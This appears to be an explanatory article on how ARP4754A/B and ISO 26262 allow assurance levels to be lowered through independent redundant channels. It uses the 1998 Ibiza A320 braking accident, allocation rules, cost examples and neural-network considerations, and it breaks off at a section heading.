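# Lowering assurance levels through independent channels: ARP4754A, ISO 26262, neural networks and nuclear warning

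## What is an assurance level, and why might a second channel lower it?

An assurance level is a grade of how rigorously engineers develop and check a safety-related system. They set it according to how bad the consequences of a mistake could be, so software that moves an airliner's control surfaces needs far more review and testing than software that dims the cabin lights. Civil aviation and the car industry each have a scale of such levels. In both, if two independent channels can each perform or protect a function, engineers may develop each channel to a lower level than a single channel would need. A channel is one complete path from input to output. Using two channels in this way saves money, and it may also let engineers use components, such as neural networks, that nobody knows how to check to the strictest level.

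The aviation guidelines are in ARP4754, which the engineering society SAE International first issued in November 1996. Most of the literature discusses revision A, SAE International's *ARP4754A Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2010). SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) replaced it that December. ARP4754 is not a regulation, but according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), manufacturers may use it to show that an airliner meets the regulation on system safety. For cars the standard is ISO 26262. ISO (2011) published the first edition in November of that year, for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. ISO (2018) replaced it with a second edition that adds trucks and buses and gives more guidance on failures that are not independent.

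### A braking function with two channels

On the Airbus A320 of the 1990s, a computer called the brake and steering control unit operates the normal wheel brakes. It has two channels, one in control and one in reserve, each with its own electrical supply. Each channel has a command function, which works out the braking order, and a monitor. A monitor checks another component's output and blocks or replaces it when a condition is violated. If command and monitor disagree, the channel passes control to the other. The aircraft also has alternate brakes with their own hydraulic supply. The pilots work these from the pedals through a different set of valves.

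On 21 May 1998 an A320 from Manchester landed at Ibiza with 187 people aboard, and neither its normal nor its alternate brakes worked. According to *Accident occurred on 21 May 1998* (CIAIAC, 1998), the report of Spain's accident investigation commission, the loss of the normal brakes began 52 minutes before touchdown, when the first officer pressed a button to select the low automatic braking setting. In each of the two channels, the command function and the monitor checked the button separately every 20 milliseconds, at different moments, so a press of roughly 20 to 50 milliseconds could register with one and not the other. On this flight that happened in both channels at once.

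Channel 2 passed control to channel 1. Channel 1 had the same disagreement but could not give up control because it was the last channel left. The crew received a warning about channel 2 only, and their manual listed it as a message for "crew awareness". On touchdown the command function requested hydraulic pressure, the monitor rejected the request as inconsistent, and the normal brakes stayed off. The alternate brakes should have taken over, but water and detergent had frozen inside one of their valves. The aircraft left the runway at about 50 knots and stopped against an earth bank. Nobody was seriously hurt.

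### Random failures and development errors

A random hardware failure occurs when a part breaks, wears out or jams. Analysts can work out the rate of such failures by counting them across a large fleet. After Ibiza, Airbus told operators to test the alternate brakes every week at the end of the cruise, and the tests found 40 failures among 854 A319, A320 and A321 aircraft. That is nearly one for every twenty aircraft, although the total built up over repeated checks. Analysts can compare such figures with a target. Where a hidden failure could combine with another to produce a grave outcome, the FAA accepts a design if the failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can go unnoticed is no more than 1 in 1,000. The frozen valve was not a purely random failure, because poor sealing, a design problem, probably let the water in.

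A development error is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. When investigators tested the Ibiza brake computer, they found no significant failure; the only confirmed defect was in a relay that operated some indicator lights. The computer had worked as designed, and any other unit with the same logic would have responded the same way to the same press.

This is why a development error has no failure rate in the ordinary sense. *Random Failure*, an IADC Lexicon entry that quotes an ISO technical report, states that systematic failures, the kind such errors cause, occur with probability 1 once the right conditions are present. Only the conditions are a matter of chance. An analyst who knows that short presses matter can try to estimate how often pilots make them, but cannot make such an estimate for an error that nobody has noticed. The Ibiza error was partly known. Airbus knew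 that a short press could cause a disagreement, and CIAIAC mentions earlier similar faults, though this was probably the first known case of the disagreement arising in both channels at once. Revised software came only after the accident.

Testing is not a practical way to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours, because seeing even one failure would take, on average, a billion hours of operation, or more than 100,000 years for a single aircraft. The FAA also notes that testers of highly integrated systems may be unable to identify all the states, or may face an impractical number of tests. The Brazilian, European, US and Canadian authorities therefore allow applicants to include development errors in a fault tree, the diagram that shows which combinations of events lead to an accident, but say they should not assign numerical probabilities to those errors (Certification Management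 Team, *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*).

Hardware failures and development errors can also act together. In 2005 another A320 lost its normal brakes on landing. The British Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 6/2007* (2007) lists among the causes bent driveshafts, which corrupted the wheel-speed signals, and a control system with too little tolerance of such faults. Of these two causes, only the bent driveshafts belong in a failure-rate calculation.

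### From error to hazard

The Certification Management Team describes how a design error can endanger an aircraft. The error is in the certified design from the start but has no effect until some combination of inputs, system state, environment and crew action triggers it. It then appears as a fault, meaning unwanted behaviour inside one item of hardware or software. If other parts of the design don't stop the fault from spreading, it causes a failure, meaning that something no longer works as intended. The effect of that failure on the aircraft and the people aboard is called a failure condition in aviation and a hazard in most other industries.

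The error at Ibiza was a design in which two functions sampled the same button at different times and had no way to resolve a disagreement between them. The fault was the resulting disagreement, which persisted in both channels for 52 minutes. The failure came on touchdown, when the normal brakes did not engage. Because the alternate brakes were frozen, the failure condition was a landing in which the brakes did not respond to the pedals. The crew could have cleared the disagreement before touchdown by switching the computer off and on again in flight, but the manual's entry for the warning did not include this step.

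### How severity sets the level

To choose a level, engineers list each function of the aircraft and ask what would follow if it were lost or went wrong. They place each of these failure conditions in one of five classes according to its effects. The class determines the highest probability allowed for the condition and the development assurance level, or DAL. Engineers call the level an FDAL when it applies to a function and an IDAL when it applies to an item of hardware or software.

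| Failure condition | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
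| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |

Suppose the engineers of a new airliner decide that losing all wheel braking without warning would be catastrophic. The braking function then starts at level A. If they can show that the crew would always know about the loss beforehand and could divert to a longer runway, they may be able to justify a less severe classification and therefore a lower assurance level.

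The last two columns of the table set separate requirements. The probability applies to failures that have rates, while the level sets how hard developers must look for their own mistakes. Level A therefore does not mean that anyone has measured the software to fail less than once in a billion hours. Under DO-178C, the companion standard for airborne software, level C testing must execute every statement in the program. Level B testing must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and level A testing must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. More of this work should leave fewer errors, but nobody can say how many fewer.

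Engineers set a car's automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, by rating how badly people could be hurt (S1 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would matter (E1 to E4), and how hard the outcome would be to control (C1 to C3). Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software manual, defines controllability as the avoidance of harm through timely reactions by the people involved. The highest rating on all three gives ASIL D. Each step down on any one of them lowers the result by one letter, through C and B to A, and then to QM, which stands for ordinary quality management. A is therefore the least strict ASIL in a car, although it is the strictest level in an aircraft. As in aviation, analysts working to ISO 26262 do not discuss the probability of systematic failures, according to Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, a vendor's guide.

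### Where a neural network differs

These methods suit conventional logic, meaning software or circuitry whose behaviour people write out and can trace to requirements. The Ibiza logic was wrong, but engineers could trace the error to a sampling rule and rewrite that rule.

A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic, using a large set of adjustable numbers. People choose the layout of the layers, but a training procedure sets the numbers, usually by adjusting them until the outputs come close to the right answers on a collection of labelled examples. The network's behaviour therefore comes mainly from its training data, whereas a classical program's behaviour comes from its instructions. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) draws this contrast for aviation, rail and automotive engineers.

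Training also leaves inaccuracies that don't come from anyone's mistake. The chosen type of network may be unable to represent the ideal answer exactly, the training examples are only a sample of what the system will encounter, and the training procedure may not find the best parameter values. Delseny and colleagues point out that machine-learning specialists call these inaccuracies "errors" too, though safety engineers use the word differently.

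### Why two channels may need less scrutiny than one

If the level A braking function has a single channel, one undetected development error is enough to lose the brakes. If a second channel, built differently, can stop the aircraft by itself, an accident requires an error in each channel, and both errors have to occur on the same landing. If an error disables the first channel on a given landing with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and the errors are unrelated, the chance of losing both is p₁ × p₂. When each probability is 1 in 10,000, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million, and a single channel would have to be 10,000 times more reliable to match that. It therefore seems reasonable to examine each channel less rigorously.

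Based on this intuition, ARP4754A gives a short list of permitted reductions, and ISO 26262 gives a set of permitted ways to split a requirement. The numbers above are invented. Nobody has real values for p₁ and p₂, for the same reasons that development errors can't be assigned a rate, so the size of the permitted reduction depends on engineering judgement.

All of this assumes that the channels are independent with respect to development errors, meaning that no single mistake is present in both and no single event brings out a mistake in each. Let c be the chance that a shared error disables both channels on a landing. The chance of losing both is then roughly p₁ × p₂ + c. If c is one in a million, it is a hundred times larger than the product, and reducing either channel's separate errors will hardly change the total. ISO 26262 calls failures dependent when the probability that they occur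 together is not the product of their separate probabilities.

The Ibiza computer had two channels, but they were not independent in this sense. CIAIAC describes them as "physically distinct but functionally identical". Their separate power supplies protected the aircraft against the loss of one supply, but because both channels used the same logic, the second gave no protection against a short press of a button. The FAA counts any set of failures that an applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure, so the faults in the two channels count as one. The monitors had the same weakness as the functions they checked, and on touchdown one of them shut off working hydraulic brakes.

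The alternate brakes were a better backup because they did not depend on how the computer had read the button. They failed for an unrelated reason, and CIAIAC count the two losses as independent. But the coincidence was less unlikely than it looks, because the valve could be frozen without anyone noticing until it was needed. An applicant who wants a lower level for each channel has to show that the channels are unlikely to share a mistake. How far the level may fall depends on whether the channels differ in what they are meant to do, in how engineers built them, or in both.

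## How does ARP4754A lower the level of each channel?

When two independent channels share a level A function under ARP4754A, engineers can develop one channel to level A and the other to level C, or both to level B. A lower pair, such as B with C, does not meet the guidelines. Engineers apply these rules first to functions and then to the hardware and software that carry them out.

The first edition, from 1996, used a list of architectures. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) names five of them, including a channel with a monitor and a channel with a backup. For revision A, an SAE subcommittee wrote rules based on which combinations of errors could cause an accident. Steve Beland of Boeing presented the draft at an FAA conference (*Assignment of Design Assurance Levels*, 2008).

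### From failure condition to failure set

The procedure has four steps:

1. Engineers classify a failure condition in a functional hazard assessment, and its severity sets the top level.
2. They propose an architecture and work out its functional failure sets. Each is a smallest group of functions or items whose combined failure or error causes the condition.
3. They give each function in a set an FDAL. If the functions are independent, some FDALs may be lower than the top level.
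4. They give each item of hardware or software an IDAL, which may also be lower if separate development work produced the items.

Engineers apply these steps to each failure condition. A function or item that contributes to several conditions gets the strictest level that any of them requires.

*Principles of AltaRica Language and tools for system safety assessment* (Bieber and Seguin, 2016) lists the sets of failures that would cause the loss of one hydraulic line. The line has a reservoir, distribution pipes and two pumps, one driven by an engine and the other by an electric motor. The line is lost if either the reservoir or the pipes fail, so each of these failures forms a set with one member. Otherwise, both pumps have to stop. The engine pump stops if it or the engine fails, and the electric pump stops if it or its power supply fails, which makes four sets of two.

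Analysts usually find such sets using a fault tree and call them minimal cut sets. The example concerns broken parts, but Beland's definition of a functional failure set also covers development errors. For instance, an error in the software of both pump controllers would stop the line just as two broken pumps would.

### The two options

It helps to number the levels from A = 4 down to E = 0, as Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues do in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*. Let k be the number of the top level. If a set has only one member, that member needs level k. If it has two or more independent members, engineers can choose between two options:

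- **Option 1:** one member is at k or above, and the others are at k − 2 or above.
- **Option 2:** two members are at k − 1 or above, and the others are at k − 2 or above.

These are the lowest combinations that the options allow for the two most severe classes:

| Members in the set | Catastrophic (k = 4) | Hazardous (k = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| One | A | B |
| Two | A + C, or B + B | B + D, or C + C |
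| Three | A + C + C, or B + B + C | B + D + D, or C + C + D |

For a catastrophic condition, Option 1 requires one member at level A, and Option 2 requires two at level B. B + C and C + C meet neither requirement. The levels can't be added together. If A counts as 4, B as 3 and C as 2, then C + C matches the 4 of a single A and B + C exceeds it, but both fail. Adding more channels at level C doesn't help either.

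Certification authorities who reviewed the draft saw that engineers might still arrive at four Cs. Engineers could split a level A function into two level B functions, then treat each of those as a new level B problem and split it into two Cs. Beland answers that k stays the same however many times engineers divide the function, so anything that began at level A must still have one A or two Bs in every set.

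A member's own effects can raise its level. Suppose the alternate brakes are the level C half of an A + C pair, but an error in their design could make them grab on one side during landing. If engineers class that effect as hazardous, the alternate brakes need level B. Because B + B also satisfies the rules, the normal brakes may then no longer need level A. For a major condition, where k is 2, once one member is at C or two are at D, the remaining members can fall to k − 2, which is level E, unless their own effects require a higher level.

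Beland mentions some further adjustments:

- If one channel is much more available than the other, it should generally get the higher level.
- For functions that protect against an outside event, such as fire or windshear, the level also depends on how likely the event is.
- A single level A member is acceptable, but authorities may ask the applicant to show that its development process is rigorous enough. This settles only the question of development errors. The FAA also expects designers to assume that any single element can fail, regardless of its probability, and to ensure that the result is not catastrophic.
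- Relays, valves and mechanical parts can count as equivalent to level A if engineers have fully tested or analysed them against their requirements and the relevant failure conditions.

Because of the allowance for simple parts, a simple hydraulic backup could be the level A member of a pair, so that a complicated brake computer could be level C. This arrangement protects against loss of braking, but may not protect against braking at the wrong moment.

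### Finding the cheapest assignment

Most items belong to more than one set, so lowering one item's level can require raising another's. Sorokos and colleagues illustrate this with four items and four level A sets: {1}, {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}. They assume that an item costs 50 to develop at level A, 40 at B, 20 at C, 5 at D and nothing at E.

Item 1 is alone in its set, so it needs level A. Item 2 can then be at C. Because item 2 is at C, item 3 has to be at A, and item 4 can be at C. The total cost of A, C, A, C is 50 + 20 + 50 + 20 = 140. The levels A, A, C, C cost the same. Putting items 2 and 3 both at B would cost 150, and developing everything to A would cost 200. The answer depends on the assumed prices. If level B cost less than 35, A, B, B, C would be the cheapest assignment.

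The number of possible allocations grows quickly with the number of items. An example wheel-braking system from ARP4761, the companion guidelines on safety assessment, had 531,441. That is 3¹², the number for twelve items with three possible levels each. Sorokos and colleagues wrote a program that builds the fault trees from a model of the system and then looks for the allocation with the lowest total cost. It changes some of the levels, compares the results and keeps a list of recent attempts so that it doesn't repeat them. It reached the same cost on every run, and a check of all the possible allocations found nothing cheaper.

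Researchers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA had already formalized the allocation rules in 2011 (Bieber, Delmas and Seguin, in *DALculus*). Their tool can check an allocation that engineers propose or search for a better one. Written as constraints, the two options require that in every set, all members are at k − 2 or above, and either one member reaches k or two reach k − 1. According to Sorokos and colleagues, the ONERA method starts from a list of minimal cut sets, whereas theirs starts from the system model.

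It is harder to establish whether the members of a set are independent. Sorokos and colleagues handle this by including common causes, such as a shared power supply or a fire, in the model. They say their method accounts for all possible sources of failure, but it can only account for causes that an analyst has entered. If two teams misread a requirement in the same way and nobody has thought of that possibility, the program will treat their products as independent and lower their levels.

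### Independence of functions and of items

The FDAL sets how carefully engineers develop and check the requirements for a function. The IDAL does the same for the design of an item, and for software it determines which objectives of DO-178C apply. ARP4754A recognises a separate kind of independence for each level.

Functional independence means that the channels have different functions and requirements, so one mistaken or misunderstood requirement is unlikely to affect both. For example, wheel brakes and thrust reversers both slow an aircraft on the runway, but they work differently and have different requirements. Item development independence means that the channels use different hardware or software, so one design error, or one fault in a programming language or design tool, is unlikely to affect both. Two teams could achieve this by building different brake computers from the same requirements,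 but both computers would share any mistake in those requirements.

For a catastrophic condition with two channels, the four combinations work out as follows:

| Are the functions independent? | Are the items independent? | Lowest FDALs | Lowest IDALs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A + C or B + B | A + C or B + B, subject to a cross-check |
| Yes | No | A + C or B + B | A for the common item |
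| No | Yes | A | A + C or B + B |
| No | No | A | A |

Two brake channels that run identical software have the same weakness as the two at Ibiza and are in the bottom row. The functional failure set for losing both channels has only one member, the program, so the level isn't reduced. Beland states that physical redundancy and separate installation don't influence the level, so the software still needs IDAL A even if the second computer is in another part of the aircraft.

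Suppose the wheel brakes and the thrust reversers use a common software item. Their requirements differ, so their FDALs may be lower, but the common software needs the full level because one error in it could disable both. Engineers use a common mode analysis to look for such sharing. If two functions run on the same computer, engineers also have to show that partitions keep them apart. If they can't, they may have to raise the FDALs again.

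When both kinds of independence are present, the function levels and the item levels can each be acceptable while a combination of the two is not. Suppose channel 1 has an FDAL of A and an IDAL of C, while channel 2 has an FDAL of C and an IDAL of A. The two functions form an acceptable A + C pair, and so do the two items. But the aircraft would also lose both channels if a coding error disabled channel 1 and a requirements error disabled channel 2, which is an unacceptable C + C combination. Beland therefore tells engineers to check each channel's function level against the other channel's item level, and to reassign the levels if a combination breaks the rules.

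### Loss of function and wrong output

A brake computer can endanger an aircraft by failing to brake on landing or by braking during take-off. The FAA counts both loss of function and malfunction as failures, and the two usually have different functional failure sets. Beland says the 1996 guidelines were rewritten partly because they did not clearly separate loss from erroneous output.

The table compares three simple designs. It assumes that the monitor blocks the computer's output when it detects a problem, and that the backup acts only after the computer has handed over control.

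| Design | Sets for loss of braking | Sets for wrong braking |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | {computer} | {computer} |
| Computer with monitor | {computer}, {monitor} | {computer, monitor} |
| Computer with backup | {computer, backup} | {computer} |

With a monitor, a wrong command reaches the brakes only if the computer issues it and the monitor misses it. If wrong braking is catastrophic, the monitor can be at level A and the computer at level C. Fenn and colleagues call this allocation typical, because the monitor can be simple enough to verify thoroughly while the computer does the complicated work. They add that the allocation assumes loss of function is less of a concern.

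The sets show that the computer's level depends on that assumption, because the computer can lose the function by itself, either by producing nothing or by producing something the monitor correctly blocks. If losing the brakes is a major condition, level C is enough for the computer. If it is hazardous, the computer needs level B. If it is catastrophic, the computer needs level A, so the monitor has not lowered its level. The monitor also adds a way to lose the brakes, since it may reject a correct command, as it did at Ibiza.

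A backup has the opposite effect. Braking is lost only if both the main channel and the backup fail, so one can be at level A and the other at level C. According to Fenn and colleagues, the main channel is usually at A and the backup at C, but designers who use machine learning in the main channel could reverse the levels. However, a wrong command from the main channel can reach the brakes even if the backup has no error. If that would be catastrophic, the main channel still needs level A.

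The backup also has to take over when the main channel fails. In the basic design that Fenn and colleagues describe, the main channel must detect its own failure, shut itself down and alert the backup. If one error both stops the braking and prevents the main channel from detecting the failure, the backup never acts, and the failure set for loss of braking again has only one member. Fenn and colleagues expect self-diagnosis to be harder with machine learning than with traditional software.

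Designers can combine the two arrangements, so that a monitor checks the computer and switches to a backup when it finds a problem. There are now three pairs to consider:

- **Computer and monitor:** the computer issues a wrong command and the monitor misses it.
- **Computer and backup:** the computer fails, the monitor switches correctly, and the backup fails too.
- **Monitor and backup:** the monitor rejects a working computer, and the backup then fails.

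If loss and wrong output are both catastrophic, a computer at level C requires a monitor and a backup, both at level A. Alternatively, all three can be developed to level B. Either way, all three must be independent of one another.

A monitor for a neural network is also harder to keep simple. Fenn and colleagues point out that checking that values are within a set range may not show whether the network's output is safe in the circumstances. Designers can add more checks, but each one makes the monitor more complex and may make it harder to verify to level A.

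### How regulators treat credit for architecture

Aviation authorities accept lower levels for independent channels, but not for the work that joins the channels together. The reviewers of the 2008 draft objected that two level B items do not easily make a level A function. Beland replied that the items could be at level B, but engineers would still have to develop and integrate the whole function at level A. The published ARP4754A keeps a similar condition, which Garmin quotes in a comment to the European aviation regulator: the process of establishing that the functions or items are independent "should remain level A" (EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017)). Beland also said that the rules did not endorse n-version programming, in which several teams write programs to the same specification.

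EASA's document records a dispute over how prominently official guidance should mention the reductions. The agency had proposed a table that matched catastrophic conditions with level A, hazardous ones with level B and so on. Thales objected that readers might think combinations such as A + C + C were no longer acceptable, and Textron Aviation raised the same concern about two channels at level B. Airbus objected to treating an assurance level as a safety objective. EASA replaced the proposed text with wording from Thales and Airbus that "credit can be taken from system architecture", with functional and item development independence as the examples.

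The FAA recognises the methods in ARP4754 and ARP4761 as valid "when correctly applied". An applicant can't justify a lower level simply by counting channels, because the safety analysis has to cover both malfunction and loss of function.

ARP4754B left the principles of assignment unchanged, but the detailed procedure moved to ARP4761A, a revision of the safety-assessment guidelines that SAE released at the same time. ARP4761A has a dedicated appendix on FDALs and IDALs (Jama Software, *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure*). Engineers who want to lower a level now need both documents. Both use the same wheel-braking system as a worked example, with ARP4754B covering its development and ARP4761A its safety assessment (Balashova (2024), in *Release of ARP4754B*).

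Official recognition of the new edition, ARP4754B, is uneven. The FAA has not revised its 2011 circular recognising ARP4754A to cite the new edition, although according to a 2026 FAA issues list, the circular covers the new edition's required aspects (Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*). In Europe, EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024) gives guidance on using a structured approach such as the one in ARP4754B, but this kind of memorandum is not a formally adopted means of compliance. In June 2026, SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published notices to clarify parts of the guidelines that readers might misinterpret. SAE's *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) describes its contents as recommendations, not regulatory requirements.

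## How does ISO 26262 divide a safety requirement?

Under ISO 26262, engineers can replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones at lower ASILs if sufficiently independent parts of the car carry them out. For example, one ASIL D requirement may become two at ASIL B. This is usually called ASIL decomposition, but Ward and Crozier (2012) consider "requirements decomposition" more appropriate in *The uses and abuses of ASIL decomposition in ISO 26262*. Engineers divide the requirement, and the lower levels follow from that. The rules are in a clause of Part 9 titled "Requirements decomposition with respect to ASIL tailoring" (ISO's *Road vehicles*).

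Engineers first write at least one safety goal for each hazard, such as "avoid the undesired activation of the motor", and give it the hazard's ASIL. From the goal they derive more detailed requirements for the system, its hardware and its software. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that each new requirement inherits the highest ASIL of the requirements it comes from. Without decomposition, an ASIL D goal can therefore lead to ASIL D work on every sensor and program that could violate it.

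### The permitted schemes

| Original ASIL | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

In a label such as B(D), the first letter is the ASIL to which engineers develop the new requirement, and the letter in brackets is the ASIL of the safety goal. Engineers therefore develop an element marked B(D) to ASIL B, but some of the work on it still follows the rules for ASIL D. They may decompose a requirement more than once, and the letter in brackets stays the same. For instance, C(D) could become B(D) + A(D).

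In *Assisted Assignment of Automotive Safety Requirements*, Azevedo, Parker and colleagues number the levels QM = 0, A = 1, B = 2, C = 3 and D = 4. A pair of levels is acceptable if its sum is at least the original ASIL's number. Engineers can exceed the minimum, but that usually costs more.

As in aviation, one failure may contribute to several hazards. In *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018) analyse an electric car with two kinds of brake. Electromechanical brakes draw power from an auxiliary battery, and motors in the wheels slow the car by charging the main battery. If both batteries fail, the rear wheels lose their braking, a hazard they rate ASIL C. Levels A and B for the two batteries would be enough for that hazard alone. But the same failures also remove braking from all four wheels, which they rate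 ASIL D, so the two levels have to total 4.

Parker and colleagues assign a cost of 0 to QM, 10 to A, 20 to B, 40 to C and 50 to D, because experience suggests that the largest increase is from B to C. On this scale, B + B costs 40, while C + A and D + QM each cost 50, the same as a single element at ASIL D. These last two splits save money only if the actual costs differ from the scale or the car already has a suitable second element.

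### What engineers must show

Each new requirement must satisfy the original one by itself. For example, if the original requirement is to prevent a motor from starting unexpectedly, each element must be able to prevent it even when the other has failed. Two requirements that each do half the job are not redundant, even if their levels add up to the original level. Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, add that both elements must serve the same safety goal and have the same safe state, the condition in which the system no longer poses an unreasonable risk.

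The elements must also be sufficiently independent, which engineers establish with a dependent failure analysis. If they can't place the two requirements on sufficiently independent elements, both requirements keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019).

Some work stays at the original ASIL even when the decomposition is valid. Engineers who have developed two elements to B(D) must still integrate and test them together under the rules for ASIL D. The confirmation measures (reviews, audits and assessments of whether the project has achieved functional safety) also follow the original ASIL.

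Dividing a requirement doesn't loosen the targets for random hardware failure either. Schildbach gives these targets in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The limit is 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for ASIL B or C. Two elements at B(D) don't get the 100 FIT limit, because the whole design still has to meet 10 FIT. The failure calculation already accounts for the second element, so a looser target would count the same redundancy twice.

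### A valid example: keeping a motor off

Favaro and Piovesan work through the example of a motor controller. They presented it in February 2011, nine months before ISO published the first edition of the standard, but they use the same three schemes for ASIL D. The controller reads several sensors and decides when the motor should run. The safety goal, rated ASIL D, is to avoid running the motor unless the correct sensor readings require it, and the safe state is to have the motor off. Each sensor measures something different, and a fault in any one could start the motor, so the sensors and the control software all begin at ASIL D.

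Some components can be assigned a lower level before any decomposition. The motor is a brushless three-phase type, which turns only if it receives precisely timed signals. A broken driver circuit couldn't produce those signals by accident. The driver, its command line and the motor therefore can't violate the safety goal by themselves, so they can drop to QM. This argument might not work with a different type of motor.

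The hazard analysis also shows that unwanted activation is dangerous only above a certain speed, so the engineers add a safety mechanism that keeps the motor off above that speed. They also have to decompose the requirement and show that the mechanism is independent of the original controller before they can lower the level of anything else.

Favaro and Piovesan choose to run the mechanism on a separate programmable gate array, a chip that engineers can configure as a simple circuit. If it ran as a second program on the same processor, they would have to examine the shared operating system, firmware, memory and arithmetic circuits, which they conclude raises too many issues. The gate array has its own clock and power supply, costs about a tenth as much as a full microprocessor, and runs no software. It reads a speed sensor and disables the motor's driver above the threshold.

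Each requirement now meets the safety goal alone. If the processor works correctly, it doesn't start the motor without reason, even if the gate array has failed. If the gate array and its speed sensor work correctly, the motor can't run at a dangerous speed, whatever the processor commands. The three possible allocations have different practical consequences:

| Main processor | Gate array and speed sensor | Favaro and Piovesan's assessment |
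|---|---|---|
| QM(D) | D(D) | Attractive if the processor runs many non-critical functions and the few critical ones share a safe state |
| B(D) | B(D) | Too expensive, because it amounts to two equivalent processors with different software |
| C(D) | A(D) | Useful if the project has to reuse a simple safety element from an older design |

### An invalid example: front and rear steering

*Article #302*, by the functional-safety consultant sakurai (2020), quotes Ward and Crozier's description of a simplified car with steer-by-wire, in which electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels. A sensor reads the driver's movement of the steering wheel, and an electronic control unit turns it into commands for one actuator on the front axle and another on the rear. One ASIL D requirement is that a failure of these actuators must not leave the car without directional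 control.

Splitting this requirement by axle would be a mistake. The front actuator would have to provide directional control at C(D) and the rear actuator at A(D). These ratings match a permitted scheme, but neither new requirement satisfies the original. If the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels can't steer the car normally. The two actuators also take their commands from the same control unit, so one error there could misdirect both. Sakurai (2020), in *Article #303*, describes the mistake as decomposing the elements instead of the requirement.

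A valid split would need two means of steering, each able to keep the car under control whatever the other did. Measuring the driver's input is easier to duplicate, because several sensors can each read the full position of the steering wheel. Ward and Crozier's paper also shows engineers decomposing the sensing requirement in two stages for three redundant sensors.

### A function and its monitor

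Under ISO 26262, when one element performs a function and another, the safety mechanism or monitor, guards against its failures, the monitor should get the higher of the two levels. The function must still have a safety requirement of its own.

The example in sakurai (2018), *ASILデコンポジション (2)*, is a control unit that must not switch on a certain actuator while the car is moving. Software on a microcontroller normally decides when to send the "on" signal, and a hardware circuit cuts the signal off whenever the car moves. Both get the same requirement to send no "on" signal during driving. The circuit gets D(D) and the microcontroller QM(D), so the company can reuse its existing software and needs the expensive safety process only for a fairly simple circuit. Favaro and Piovesan's third allocation departs from this recommendation by putting the processor at C(D) and the monitor at A(D). They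 concede that the reverse is usually the intuitive choice, but the older monitor might be too simple for more demanding work.

The QM(D) label covers only systematic failures. When a reader asked what remained for the microcontroller to do, sakurai replied that its random hardware failures still had to meet the ASIL D targets. The same reader described an example from AUTOSAR, a partnership that publishes standards for car software. The original requirement, at ASIL B, is to determine the state of a light switch correctly. Four requirements at QM(B) cover reading the input, configuring it, converting it and passing it on. A fifth, at B(B), is for a monitor to detect faults that could violate the safety goal. This design has no second detector if the monitor misses a fault, whereas each element in an A(B) + A(B) design could have its own detector.

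As in aviation, a monitor that switches a function off protects against unwanted action but not against loss of that function. Schildbach argues that the first edition of ISO 26262 tacitly assumed that a car becomes safe once it detects a fault and switches the function off, and that this assumption doesn't hold for automated vehicles, which have to keep operating. He expected the second edition to address the problem by treating availability as a property of the system. Even as the QM(D) part of a D(D) + QM(D) split, a component that can't meet any ASIL, such as a neural network, would still need to satisfy the original requirement by itself.

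### How engineers misuse decomposition

Ward and Crozier say that engineers often treat decomposition as an objective. In a passage reproduced in *Article #299* (sakurai, 2020), they describe engineers who begin with an ASIL D goal, ask "how can it be decomposed into ASIL B elements?", and then assemble lower-level parts without checking whether the parts are independent or whether the architecture supports redundant requirements. According to sakurai, the same question is typical in Japan, where some engineers assign a low ASIL directly to an element because they want to lower the level.

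Favaro and Piovesan list ten misconceptions about decomposition, several of which concern cost. Decomposition in software is often more expensive than adding hardware, because the programs have to be diverse and independent, though engineers may expect it to be cheaper. The standard does not require decomposition, and it is not the only way to lower a level, though engineers may assume both. They can sometimes lower the level directly by examining the technology more closely, as in the case of the motor's driver. On a microcontroller that runs many functions at different ASILs, a valid decomposition may be practically impossible. Sometimes proving independence costs more than the lower levels save.

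It is also a mistake to treat decomposition as a way of relaxing hardware targets. Favaro and Piovesan trace the confusion to IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives. They say the corresponding technique in IEC 61508 mainly addressed random failures, while decomposition in ISO 26262 mainly addresses systematic ones.

Azevedo and colleagues also report that practitioners interpret and apply decomposition differently, citing D'Ambrosio and Debouk's *ASIL Decomposition: The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2013). Parker and colleagues partly blame the standard, saying that it has too few examples and that its lack of clarity often leads to mistakes. The 2018 edition does include an informative annex with example architectures.

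### Why multiplying two failure rates is wrong

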